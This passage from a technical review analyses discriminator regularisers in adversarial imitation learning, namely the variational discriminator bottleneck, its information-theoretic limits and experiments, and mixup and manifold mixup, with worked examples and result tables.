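Peng and colleagues describe the VDB as an adaptive variant of instance noise. In the two-point example of instance noise, the best σ shrank in proportion to the remaining distance between the agent and the expert, so the noise had to be annealed on a schedule. The VDB's encoder can instead magnify the distance as the agent gets closer to the expert. If it placed the codes of two states at −1 and +1 when the states were one unit apart, it can learn to place them there when the states are 0.1 apart, using the same number of nats. The size of the noise relative to the remaining difference can therefore stay the same without a schedule.

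Training the encoder also determines which differences the noise hides. Instance noise blurs every coordinate of the state equally, whether or not the coordinate helps to tell expert from agent. In the VDB, encoding information about a coordinate that does not help with classification raises the penalty without changing the classification loss, so training pushes such coordinates out of the code. Peng and colleagues hypothesise that this directs the learner towards the most telling differences. Those differences may not matter for the task, since anything that identifies the source of the data can lower the classification loss.

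### Does a limit below one bit prevent perfect separation?

Peng and colleagues argue that telling two classes apart takes at least 1 bit, so a limit of I_c < 1 stops the discriminator from separating them perfectly. They do not work out how much accuracy a given limit allows, but standard inequalities give an answer.

The code depends on the label only through the state. The data-processing inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain in general terms, then implies that the code cannot hold more information about the label than about the state:

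I(label; Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ I_c

Perfect classification of the noisy codes would require I(label; Z) to equal the whole uncertainty in the label, which is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. A limit below this value rules that out, so the argument is correct for noisy codes. The KL formula uses natural logarithms, so the limit is in nats and the threshold is 0.693 rather than 1. A limit of 0.5 therefore allows 0.72 bits, while someone who set it to 0.9, thinking it was in bits, would allow 1.3 bits, more than the label needs.

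Imperfect separation can still be very accurate. Fano's inequality relates the uncertainty that remains about a label to the probability of guessing it wrongly. The version that Scarlett and Cevher state first gives no information when there are only two classes, because its lower bound on the error is then never above zero. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states a sharper form, which for two classes becomes

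H(label | Z) ≤ h(ε), with h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

where H(label | Z) is the remaining uncertainty and ε is the error rate. With a limit of 0.5 nats, at least 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats of uncertainty must remain. Solving h(ε) = 0.193 gives an error rate of 4.8%, so accuracy on noisy codes can be as high as 95%.

A Gaussian code that satisfies the KL constraint cannot quite reach that upper limit. If the code has opposite means for the expert and the agent, and the same noise for both, its highest accuracy when the KL divergence is capped at I_c is Φ(√(e^(2I_c) − 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this accuracy with the upper limit; neither column comes from Peng and colleagues.

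| I_c in nats | In bits | Ceiling from Fano's inequality | Best symmetric Gaussian code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 72% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 81% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.693 | 1 | 100% | 96% |
| 1 | 1.44 | 100% | 99.4% |

Peng and colleagues used limits of 0.1 and 0.2 for generating images, which restrict the discriminator much more than the 0.5 they used for motion. A code of 128 numbers doesn't relax the limit, because the limit applies to the total across all coordinates. Spreading 0.5 nats evenly over 128 coordinates would lower the best accuracy from 90% to 84%.

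Peng and colleagues' measurements fit these figures. While the agent learned a dance, the accuracy of the VAIL discriminator settled near 80%. The GAIL discriminator quickly learned to separate the data accurately, even with instance noise on its inputs. When they kept the random codes but removed the KL limit, accuracy rose more slowly and still became nearly perfect. The lower accuracy of VAIL's discriminator therefore depended on the KL limit, not just on the randomness.

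### Noisy codes in training, clean codes in the reward

The inequalities apply to the noisy codes that the classifier receives in training, but step 5 of the algorithm computes the reward at the mean code μ(s), without noise. Peng and colleagues found that this adequately approximates averaging over the noise, and later work such as *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) computes VAIL's reward in the same way.

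A code with a single coordinate shows how much difference the choice can make. This example is not from the paper but uses its formulas. If the encoder gives every expert state a mean of +1 and every agent state a mean of −1, with variance 1, each state's KL divergence from the prior is ½(1 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0.5 nats, exactly the limit. The mutual information is lower, about 0.34 nats, because the upper bound is loose when the codes form two clusters.

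The optimal logit for a code z is 2z. With this logit, the discriminator classifies 84% of noisy codes correctly, because noise puts the other 16% on the wrong side of zero. But it classifies every state correctly when it uses the mean of the code, where it outputs 0.88 for every expert state and 0.12 for every agent state. The corresponding GAIL rewards are 2.13 and 0.13.

Averaging the reward over noisy codes would change little. The two rewards become 2.36 and 0.36, and the gap between them stays at 2. If all states have equally noisy codes, a higher mean logit always gives a higher average reward, so both methods rank the states in the same order. The order could change if the noise varied between states, because the GAIL reward curves upwards and its average therefore rises with the noise.

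Arjovsky and Bottou's warning about scoring clean samples with a discriminator trained on noisy ones applies less here. A linear classifier cannot be wrong only on clean codes, because the weights that classify the noisy codes also determine its output at the mean code. However, the encoder is a deep network that receives clean states, and it may give a misleading code to a state unlike any in its training data.

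So the information limit restricts how confident the discriminator can be, but need not change how its reward orders the states. This restriction can itself be useful for the GAIL reward. Suppose the encoder gives three agent states, listed from worst to best walking, the means −1, −0.8 and −0.5. The table compares the rewards from the discriminator above with those from one whose logits are ten times as large, as might happen after long training without a limit.

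| State | Mean code | GAIL reward, logit 2z | GAIL reward, logit 20z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | −1 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Stumbles | −0.8 | 0.18 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Nearly walks | −0.5 | 0.31 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Expert | 1 | 2.13 | 20 |

Both discriminators rank the states in the same order, but only the first gives reward differences the agent could realistically learn from. Under the AIRL reward, which equals the logit, the two rewards would differ by a constant factor of ten, which does not change the best policy. Part of the case for the bottleneck therefore depends on VAIL's use of the GAIL reward.

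### Where differences between agent states come from

That table assumes that the encoder gives better agent states better codes. The VDB's objective does not require this when the expert and agent data do not overlap. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that, if the input determines the label, a noisy copy of the label is an optimal code. Such a code reveals the label with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. The probability can be chosen to give any amount of information up to the full label, and no other code with the same amount of information predicts the label better. They call these codes trivial because the codes retain nothing else about the input.

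The VDB has a solution of the same kind. Suppose the encoder is flexible enough to give each state any code, and the classifier is fixed. An agent state that the expert never visits then adds to the loss the expected value of log(1 + exp(w·z + b)) and a multiple of the KL divergence of its code from the prior. Both terms depend only on the state's μ and σ, through the same formula for every such state. Both are also convex in μ and σ, the second strictly so, so there is exactly one best code. At the optimum, every such state therefore receives the same code and the same reward. In the one-coordinate example, that reward is 0.13 whether the walker falls or nearly walks.

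Instance noise rules out this solution because it mixes neighbouring states before they reach the discriminator. The VDB adds noise after the encoder, which may already have removed the differences between agent states. The codes of the two classes overlap, as Peng and colleagues intend, but this does not guarantee that the reward varies within the agent's data.

Real training is unlikely to reach this optimum. The encoder is trained for a limited number of steps while the policy keeps changing the data, and neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A state between the agent's usual states and the expert's will therefore often receive a code in between. Where the expert and the agent visit the same states, the best code also depends on how often each visits them, so the density ratio still affects the reward. The information limit keeps these differences between states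 from disappearing into the flat part of the GAIL reward, but the differences themselves have to come from the network, the data or incomplete training. Experiments are needed to show whether they are large enough and rank the states sensibly.

### What Theorem A.1 guarantees

Peng and colleagues support the method with Theorem A.1, which extends a result by Arjovsky and Bottou on the gradient that a GAN's generator receives under instance noise. In the earlier result, the gradient with an optimal discriminator is a sum of pulls towards real samples and pushes away from generated ones, each weighted by the noise density evaluated at the distance between the two samples. When the samples are far apart and the noise is small, the weights can be close to zero, and the generator barely learns.

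The VDB version measures the distances between mean codes. For a generated sample g, the gradient of log(1 − D) averages terms of the form

a ∫ p(μ(g)|x) ∇‖μ(g) − μ(x)‖² dp_real(x) − b ∫ p(μ(g)|x) ∇‖μ(g) − μ(x)‖² dp_gen(x)

where a and b are positive and p(μ(g)|x) is the density that the code distribution of x assigns to the mean code of g. The theorem states that these densities always exceed a positive number C(I_c), which approaches a positive constant as the limit tightens. The reason is geometric. A KL divergence of at most I_c keeps each mean code within √(2I_c) of the origin, so no two mean codes can be more than 2√(2I_c) apart. With a limit of 0.5 the greatest distance is 2, as between the codes at −1 and +1. The KL limit also keeps the noise from becoming very small or very large, so every code distribution has some density at every other mean.

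The proof makes two simplifying assumptions:

- **The KL limit holds for every state separately.** Training enforces only an average. A state that makes up 1% of the data could cost 50 nats, enough for a mean code of length 10, if the other 99% cost nothing. Peng and colleagues note that raising β according to the largest violation would enforce the limit state by state, but they found the average easier to optimise.
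- **The noise has the same variance for every input.** The encoder in their experiments learns a variance for each state. They expect the proof to carry over, with more work.

Even where both assumptions hold, the theorem bounds only the weights, not the whole gradient. Each weight multiplies the slope of a squared distance between codes, and this slope is zero wherever the encoder is flat. The perfect discriminator that Arjovsky and Bottou proved to exist for data in separate regions is flat at those data. Stretching its output to run from −1 to +1 gives an encoder that uses 0.5 nats for every input with unit noise, so it satisfies every assumption of Theorem A.1 at the limit Peng and colleagues used. Its slope is zero at every generated sample, so the generator receives no gradient. This is the constant-code solution again, with the generator in place of the policy. Peng and colleagues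 interpret the theorem as showing that the gradient does not vanish, but their proof does not establish this.

The theorem also doesn't provide a useful minimum for the size of the gradient. With 128 coordinates and a limit of 0.5, C(I_c) is about 10⁻⁷³. The actual gradient need not be tiny, because much of that small value comes from the ordinary scale of densities in 128 dimensions, which the factors a and b offset.

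A further gap for imitation learning is that the policy in VAIL never receives this gradient. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain where the gradient stops in GAIL. The gradient with respect to the action stops at the random draw from the policy, and the algorithm discards the gradient with respect to the state.

Baram and colleagues restored the missing path by learning a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The discriminator's gradient can then flow back through the predicted states and actions to the policy. A bound on that gradient would matter for such a method. VAIL instead trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses only the reward's values.

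## What the bottleneck did in motion and video imitation

Theory does not settle whether a discriminator with a bottleneck gives better states higher scores, because an encoder could also satisfy the information limit by giving every unsuccessful state the same code. Peng and colleagues tested the method by training a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom to perform a backflip, a cartwheel, a dance, a run and a spin kick, each learned from a single motion-capture clip of about 100 samples. They compared VAIL, with and without a gradient penalty, against four versions of GAIL: one with no regulariser, one with noise on the discriminator's inputs, one with noise on its last hidden layer and one with the same gradient penalty. They trained each method three times per motion.

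### The humanoid comparison

The score is the average difference in joint rotation between the character and the clip, in radians, over an episode of up to 20 seconds. If the character's torso touches the ground, the episode ends and the remaining time counts as the maximum error, π.

The table also includes two methods for comparison. The hand-designed reward comes from DeepMimic, an earlier method by Peng and others that rewards the character at every step for staying close to the clip. The first row shows results for a reimplementation of Merel and colleagues' 2017 adversarial method, which uses a different discriminator network. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

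| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merel and colleagues' method | 1.33 ± 0.03 | 1.47 ± 0.12 | 2.61 ± 0.30 | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 1.82 ± 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.16 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 1.07 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL, input noise | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.95 ± 0.14 |
| GAIL, hidden-layer noise | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 1.14 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.09 |
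| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.32 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| VAIL | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.21 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

VAIL halved GAIL's error on the backflip and the cartwheel and cut it by about two thirds on the dance and the spin kick. It had little room to improve on running, where plain GAIL's error was already within 0.03 radians of the hand-designed reward's. The gradient penalty alone did slightly better than VAIL on running, so Peng and colleagues' statement that VAIL beat the other adversarial methods on every skill is a little too strong.

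Input noise cut the backflip error from 0.74 to 0.42 and helped on the dance, but it made the cartwheel and the run slightly worse. This fits the two-point example, in which the right amount of noise depends on how far the agent is from the expert. That distance presumably differs between a backflip and a run.

Hidden-layer noise is the closest control for the information limit, because it also puts noise inside the network but has no KL limit. It improved on GAIL for all five motions, though by much less than VAIL did on the four harder ones. On the dance, for example, it reduced the error from 1.31 to 1.14, while VAIL reduced it to 0.40. Most of VAIL's gain on the harder motions therefore seems to come from the limit rather than the noise.

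With only three runs per method, some of the differences are weak evidence. VAIL's backflip error of 0.36 ± 0.13 is not clearly lower than the 0.42 ± 0.02 with input noise. On the dance, the ranges for VAIL and the gradient penalty overlap. The evidence is strongest on the cartwheel and the spin kick, where VAIL's lead over every method without a bottleneck is much larger than the spread between runs.

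Peng and colleagues expected the bottleneck and the gradient penalty to complement each other, since the bottleneck counters vanishing gradients and the penalty counters exploding ones. The combination had the lowest error of the adversarial methods on every motion except the backflip. It reduced the standard deviation on the dance from 0.21 to 0.01, and it beat the hand-designed reward on the dance and the run. On the other three motions, its error was 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the hand-designed reward.

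### What the error measure and the network contribute

The penalty for falling makes the scores harder to interpret. A character that tracked the backflip with an error of 0.2 radians and fell after 82% of the episode would score 0.74, the same as GAIL's average. In that case, the reward might be informative about the motion but too weak to prevent an occasional fall. A character that stayed upright but performed every flip badly could get the same score, and it would not have learned the motion from the reward at all. Behavioural cloning scored between 2.63 and 3.01 on the five motions, which means the character fell almost at once, even though the method had 10,000 samples that included actions.

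The discriminator's design also made a large difference. Peng and colleagues gave the network a phase variable that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, and the discriminator's weights change with the phase by interpolating between five learned sets. In the table, switching from Merel and colleagues' method to plain GAIL lowers the error by more radians on every motion than adding the bottleneck to GAIL, which gives VAIL. But the bottleneck gives the larger percentage reduction on every motion except running.

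When Peng and colleagues replaced this network in VAIL with an ordinary one of similar size, performance fell on the harder skills, and it fell further when they also removed the phase variable. VAIL's results therefore depend on giving the discriminator information about which part of the clip the character should be performing. With that information, the discriminator only has to compare a pose with the few expert poses from the same moment. This probably makes its score behave more like a distance to the correct pose, which would help it rank poor states sensibly. The bottleneck might contribute less where no phase information is available.

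These experiments measured the final policies and the discriminator's accuracy, but didn't directly test whether the reward ranked the agent's states correctly. Lower error with the same policy algorithm is good indirect evidence that it did, particularly on a backflip, which a character can't learn just by trying not to fall.

### Why an adaptive penalty works better than a fixed one

The results above used the adaptive multiplier β, which did better overall than any fixed value that Peng and colleagues tried. Large fixed values sped up learning only at first.

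A large fixed β plausibly fails late in training because the penalty per nat of information stays the same while the benefit of that information shrinks. Early on, the agent's behaviour is so unlike the expert's that encoding the difference reduces the classification loss by more than the penalty, even when β is large. As the agent improves, the two kinds of data overlap more, so any code is less informative about the label and reduces the loss by less. Eventually the objective is lowest when the code carries no information. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, and the reward is constant. The adaptive rule avoids this by lowering β whenever the code carries less information than its limit allows.

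### Learning to run from video

In a harder test, Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator only images. They rendered a running motion as a video of 64 × 64 pixel colour frames and trained a character to reproduce it. They used a simplified two-dimensional biped with 12 degrees of freedom, because a single camera view leaves depth ambiguous. Each frame contains 12,288 numbers, so a discriminator has many more ways to distinguish the expert from the agent than it would with a list of joint positions.

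VAIL learned to run from video, but GAIL did not, and neither did a policy rewarded for the average pixel-by-pixel similarity between its frames and the corresponding frames of the video. This is the paper's clearest example of the bottleneck making a task learnable, but it covers only one motion. The comparison also left out the gradient penalty and input noise, so it shows that GAIL needed some regulariser for this task, but not that it had to be a bottleneck. The videos were synthetic, so the discriminator didn't have to handle the differences in lighting, background and appearance between real recordings and simulations.

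#### The saliency maps

Peng and colleagues computed saliency maps to see what the discriminators had learned from the videos. These maps show how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the discriminator's output. VAIL's maps highlighted coherent patches around the character, while GAIL's had less structure. VAIL's gradients also tended to be much larger, so Peng and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck may reduce the vanishing-gradient problem.

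The maps are weaker evidence about the reward because they show where the discriminator is sensitive, not whether it gives a better stride a higher score. A discriminator could be highly sensitive to the legs and still give every clumsy gait the same near-zero score.

The size of the gradients may largely reflect the discriminator's confidence. The slope of D is the slope of its logit multiplied by D(1 − D). This factor is 0.16 when D is 0.2 but only 0.001 when D is 0.001, so two discriminators with equally steep logits could produce gradients that differ 160-fold. VAIL's policy never receives this gradient, so a larger one doesn't help it directly. A more informative test would score frames from policies of known quality and check whether better running earns higher rewards.

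The bottleneck also helped in image generation. On CIFAR-10, combining it with a gradient penalty gave an FID of 18.1, compared with 22.6 for the penalty alone, 30.7 for noise and 63.6 for an unregularised GAN. The gain was small on CelebA, a dataset of faces, where the combination had an FID of 7.25 and the unregularised GAN 7.64.

### Tests by other groups

Later studies have mostly used VAIL as a baseline for their own methods. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* trained VAIL on six Atari games, using only the first 10% of a recording that stopped when the expert lost a life. Over ten training runs per game, VAIL averaged 0.37 of the expert's score. It beat the expert only in *Krull*, where its average score of 7,937 had a standard deviation of 8,183.

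The same study added VAIL's reward to two bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations. The combination averaged 5.33 times the expert's score, compared with 4.71 times with the bonuses alone. VAIL's contribution is uncertain because most of the gain came from *Q\*bert*, where the standard deviation was larger than the mean both with and without VAIL's reward.

The study's version of VAIL may also have lacked a working information limit. The study lists a β of 1.0 and a limit of 0.2. If β stayed at 1.0, the limit had no effect on training, because it only added a constant to the loss, which doesn't change the gradient. The printed loss also applies the penalty only to agent states, which would let the encoder move the expert's codes far away without penalty and separate the two classes again. The results may therefore be weak evidence about the method Peng and colleagues proposed.

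The study didn't run GAIL on these games, so it can't isolate the effect of the bottleneck. Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, compared GAIL with the bottleneck method on Atari games, using one recording per game that lasted until the expert first lost a life. They also tested both methods on two pole-balancing tasks, with one complete demonstration each. The Atari scores are averages over five training runs and the pole-balancing scores over three. The last column gives the demonstrating expert's average score.

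| Task | Random play | GAIL | VAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | 152 | 228 | 549 | 734 |
| *Beam Rider* | 379 | 286 | 2,864 | 2,448 |
| *Breakout* | 1.3 | 1.3 | 36 | 346 |
| *Q\*bert* | 160 | 8,737 | 10,862 | 13,442 |
| *Seaquest* | 76 | 0 | 313 | 1,899 |
| *Kung Fu Master* | 414 | 1,325 | 24,616 | 23,489 |
| Inverted pendulum | – | 613 | 114 | 1,000 |
| Inverted double pendulum | – | 1,409 | 725 | 9,355 |

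VAIL beat GAIL in every game and beat the expert in two. GAIL did no better than random play in three games. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the bottleneck, although their VAIL discriminator also had an extra convolutional layer. The result agrees with the video experiment, where the discriminator also worked from images and had few demonstrations.

The pole-balancing results show the opposite, and a flat reward can't easily explain them. On the single pendulum, the true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, so any constant positive reward is equivalent to it, and a policy trained on one should learn to balance. VAIL's reward is always positive, yet its policy scored 114 out of 1,000. Either the differences in reward between states misled the policy, or the reward changed too much during training for the policy to adapt. A bottleneck doesn't necessarily prevent either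 problem. The experiment used three runs and one set of hyperparameters, so the settings may also have been poorly chosen.

### What later motion work uses instead

Peng's own later work dropped the bottleneck. *AMP* (2021), by Peng and four co-authors, introduced the adversarial motion priors that NEAR's developers later used as their comparison. Its discriminator learns by least squares to output 1 for expert transitions and −1 for the agent's, and the reward is

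r = max[0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²]

This avoids the sigmoid function, which maps all strongly negative outputs to nearly zero. A state with an output of −0.9 earns a reward of about 0.10. The loss also has a fixed target, so training doesn't keep making the outputs more extreme once the discriminator has separated the data. But the new loss doesn't remove the basic problem, because a discriminator that outputs exactly −1 on every agent state still gives a constant reward of zero.

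*AMP* adds a gradient penalty on the expert data, which Peng et al. describe as crucial for stable training. It also trains the discriminator on stored transitions from earlier policies so that it doesn't overfit to the latest batch.

The change of method doesn't show that the bottleneck was inferior. In the 2018 table, the gradient penalty alone had a higher average error than VAIL on all four acrobatic motions. That result may not apply to the later system, which learned a general style from a collection of clips, often alongside a separate task, and used no phase variable. Testing the later system with and without a bottleneck would show whether the bottleneck still helps.

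Current humanoid research largely follows the later design. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on the AMP discriminator and mentions gradient penalties and limits on the logits as optional stabilisers. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for whole-body control that includes GAIL and AMP but not VAIL.

Al-Hafez and colleagues found that the gap between adversarial and hand-designed rewards persists. On a simulated Unitree H1 robot, with 12 clips and five runs per clip, GAIL's median error in joint position was about 1.8 times that of a DeepMimic-style reward. GAIL also did worse on measures that align the two motions in time before comparing them, so timing alone doesn't explain its larger error. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of training a discriminator on high-dimensional body movements without a direct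 reward for tracking the clip at each step. VAIL narrowed a similar gap in 2018, but this benchmark doesn't test whether it would do so here.

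## Mixup: training on blends of expert and agent data

Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of samples, whereas instance noise and the bottleneck reduce the detail it can see in each sample. Every training example is a weighted average of one expert sample and one agent sample. Its label is the expert sample's weight, so a blend that is 70% expert has a target output of 0.7. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced the method for ordinary classification in *mixup* (2017) and also proposed it for GANs, to give the generator smoother gradients.

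### The loss and its optimum

For an expert sample e and an agent sample a, mixup draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and computes

x̃ = λe + (1 − λ)a

loss = −λ log D(x̃) − (1 − λ) log(1 − D(x̃))

The weight comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. With α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A large α gives mostly even blends. A small α gives blends dominated by one example, so training approaches training without mixup as α goes to zero. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) used this form for imitation and trained the discriminator only on expert-agent blends, whereas mixup for classification usually also blends pairs from the same class.

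Several pairs of samples can produce the same blend x. If m is the average of λ over those pairs, the average loss at x is −m log D − (1 − m) log(1 − D), which is lowest at D = m. The best discriminator therefore predicts the expected weight:

D*(x) = E[λ | x̃ = x]

If the agent is at 0 on a line, the expert is at 1, and λ is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the blend and its label both equal λ, so the optimal discriminator is D*(x) = x.

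| Position x | D | GAIL reward | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (agent) | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 1 (expert) | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

The GAIL reward rises smoothly from zero as the agent moves towards the expert. If the expert were at distance d instead, the output would be x/d, and the agent would earn the same reward for covering the same fraction of the distance. Mixup needs no annealing schedule because the blends always span the remaining gap. It leaves D at 0 and 1 on the pure samples and puts a slope between them, whereas instance noise keeps D away from 0 and 1 everywhere.

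The soft labels also raise the lowest loss the discriminator can reach. With uniform weights, the best discriminator in this example has a loss of 0.5 nats per blend, compared with 0.693 for one that always outputs one half. A discriminator with a loss of 0.5 can therefore still separate the pure samples perfectly.

### What happens to the density ratio

With mixup, the best discriminator still detects any mismatch between the expert's and agent's state distributions, at least when the states are bounded. If it outputs one half at every blend, the weight λ is uncorrelated with the blend. When λ is uniform between 0 and 1, their covariance is one twelfth of the difference between the expert's mean state and the agent's, so the means must match. Repeating the argument for each higher moment shows that the two distributions must be the same.

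Until the agent's distribution matches the expert's, a discriminator D trained with mixup doesn't measure the density ratio. Suppose the expert visits a cell in a grid world nine times as often as the agent. Without mixup, the optimal output there is 0.9. With mixup, a blend lands exactly on that cell only when both samples are that cell, and the expert sample's weight in these blends averages one half, so the optimum is 0.5. A continuous network would compromise between this value and the labels of nearby blends. *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* (2024) draws the same distinction for GANs, describing mixup as a penalty that smooths the training objective, whereas its own method uses blends without changing the objective. The usual argument that GAIL minimises a particular divergence between agent and expert therefore doesn't apply with mixup.

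### Perfect separation remains possible

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, derived the optimal mixup classifier for any number of classes. They proved that on a finite dataset it classifies every original sample correctly and with certainty. It is also continuous at those samples, provided that none of them lies on a line between two others whose blend would give it a conflicting label. They then trained image classifiers with α = 1024, which makes nearly every blend an even average of two images. Accuracy on the unblended training images was still within 1% of the accuracy from ordinary training.

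The paper's counterexample has three points on a line, which could represent an agent that moves at 0 or 2 metres per second and an expert that moves at 1. Its version of mixup blends agent samples with each other, so some blends land on the expert's speed with the label "agent". A small network trained this way gave the expert's speed an output of 0.84 with α = 1 but 0.40 with α = 32, which counts as a misclassification. Even then, its outputs at the agent's two speeds were below 0.01, so the expert's speed would still have earned the highest reward. Blending expert samples only with agent samples, and never agent samples with each other, avoids the conflicting labels in this example.

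Mixup makes memorisation harder. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing half the labels with random ones. With ordinary training, the network fitted almost all the random labels and ended with a test error of 44.6%. With mixup and α = 32, it fitted few of them, and the test error was 12.7%. A discriminator trained on few demonstrations could also memorise individual samples, so mixup might help it recognise expert behaviour it hasn't seen.

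### When the agent's own states get different rewards

The two-point example has only one agent state, so it can't show whether the reward distinguishes good agent states from bad ones. If the agent's states instead spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with the expert still at 1, some blends of worse states with the expert land on better states and raise the labels there. The expert's expected weight in the blends at positions 0, 0.25 and 0.5 gives discriminator outputs of 0, 0.13 and 0.28, and GAIL rewards of 0, 0.14 and 0.33. The discriminator classifies every state correctly, and its reward still distinguishes better agent states from worse ones.

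This depends on the better states lying between the worse ones and the expert. If the expert is at (1, 0) and the agent's states are spread from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the first coordinate of every blend equals λ. D is then the first coordinate, which is zero for all the agent's states. The states at (0, 0) and (0, 1) both get zero reward, even though the first is closer to the expert.

The second case becomes more likely as the number of coordinates grows. If there are fewer samples than coordinates, some linear function almost always equals 0 on all the agent's samples and 1 on all the expert's. That function is also correct on every blend, so it is an optimal discriminator, and its GAIL reward is zero on every agent sample in the batch. Even small images have thousands of coordinates, so a modest set of images can have fewer samples than coordinates. New states from the policy may fall between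 the two sets and earn more reward, but mixup does not guarantee that this reward will reflect the quality of the behaviour.

### Blends that no agent can reach

The slope between the two sets is useful only if the agent can visit states on or near it, and often it can't. For example, the average of two photographs of a robot arm in different positions shows two faint arms. Joint angles of 179 and −179 degrees point in almost the same direction, but their average, 0 degrees, points the opposite way.

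Mixup can still produce a useful reward when the blended states are physically impossible. For example, a pendulum can be described by the horizontal and vertical position of its tip, which moves on a circle of radius 1. If the expert's pendulum is upright and the agent's is hanging, the halfway blend is the centre of the circle, where the tip can never be. If the network learns the simplest function that fits the blends, its output rises steadily with the height of the tip, and the reward correctly favours swinging upwards. But the blends all lie on the vertical line through the centre, so the loss doesn't determine the output at any point on the circle other than the top and bottom.

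Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) show in *Manifold Mixup* that blending pixels can fail badly. They trained a classifier to distinguish digits rotated by −70 to −50 degrees from digits rotated by 50 to 80 degrees. They then tested it on angles between the two groups, from −30 to −10 and from 10 to 30 degrees. Its accuracy was 1.6% without mixup, 0% with pixel blends, and 94.8% with new images drawn at averaged angles.

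The experiment is deliberately idealised, since the true angle is normally unknown. But it closely resembles the problem of rewarding partial progress, because a policy that improves gradually also produces real states between the two training sets. Training on pixel blends did not enable the network to place such states correctly.

### Manifold mixup

Verma and colleagues' method, manifold mixup, blends samples inside the network. It passes both samples through the first few layers, averages their activations, and passes the average through the remaining layers, using the blended label as the target. The layer at which it blends is picked at random for each batch. Points on a straight line between hidden activations may be more meaningful than points on a straight line between pixels.

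Verma and colleagues' theory gives a reason for caution about using manifold mixup for rewards. They proved that, if the layers before the blend can represent any function, the best network's output is a linear function of the activations at the blend and equals the correct label on every training sample. Activations within a class can then vary only in directions that don't affect the output. They call this flattening and regard it as an advantage for classification, but in a discriminator it would give every agent sample an output of zero, much like the VDB solution in which all unsuccessful states share one code. Real networks flatten only partly. In a classifier of handwritten digits, manifold mixup reduced a measure of the smaller variations within each class from 78.7 to 41.0, while ordinary mixup reduced it to 66.9.

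They also tested both kinds of mixup on a GAN for CIFAR-10 that already used spectral normalisation. They kept the usual loss on pure samples and added a term for blends, leaving out blends of two real images because their average isn't a real image. A higher Inception score is better, and means that a classifier recognises the images confidently and that the images cover many classes.

| Method | Inception score | FID |
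|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation only | 7.97 ± 0.07 | 21.9 ± 0.62 |
| With ordinary mixup | 8.03 ± 0.08 | 21.4 ± 0.56 |
| With manifold mixup | 8.04 ± 0.08 | 21.2 ± 0.47 |

The gains are at most about one standard deviation, and the mixup rows are for the best of several settings. Mixup visibly stabilised training in Zhang and colleagues' earlier GAN test, but that test covered only two toy datasets of points in a plane.

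### Evidence from imitation and robot rewards

There is little direct evidence that mixup improves an imitation reward. The most useful result from Orsini and colleagues is that an α of 1 did better than 0.1 or 0.4 on almost all of the ten simulated control tasks they tried. This is likely because a higher α spreads the blends over more of the gap between expert and agent data. With α = 1, 80% of the mixing weights fall between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 52% for α = 0.4 and 19% for α = 0.1, which is close to ordinary training. In classifying ImageNet photographs, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped and large ones led to underfitting. Orsini and colleagues tried nothing above 1, so a higher value might work even better for imitation.

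Robotics researchers have used mixup mostly with a related kind of reward. In the VICE method, a person supplies images of the finished task, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from images of what the robot currently does. The classifier's output is the reward. The classifier resembles a GAIL discriminator, except that its positive examples show only the goal.

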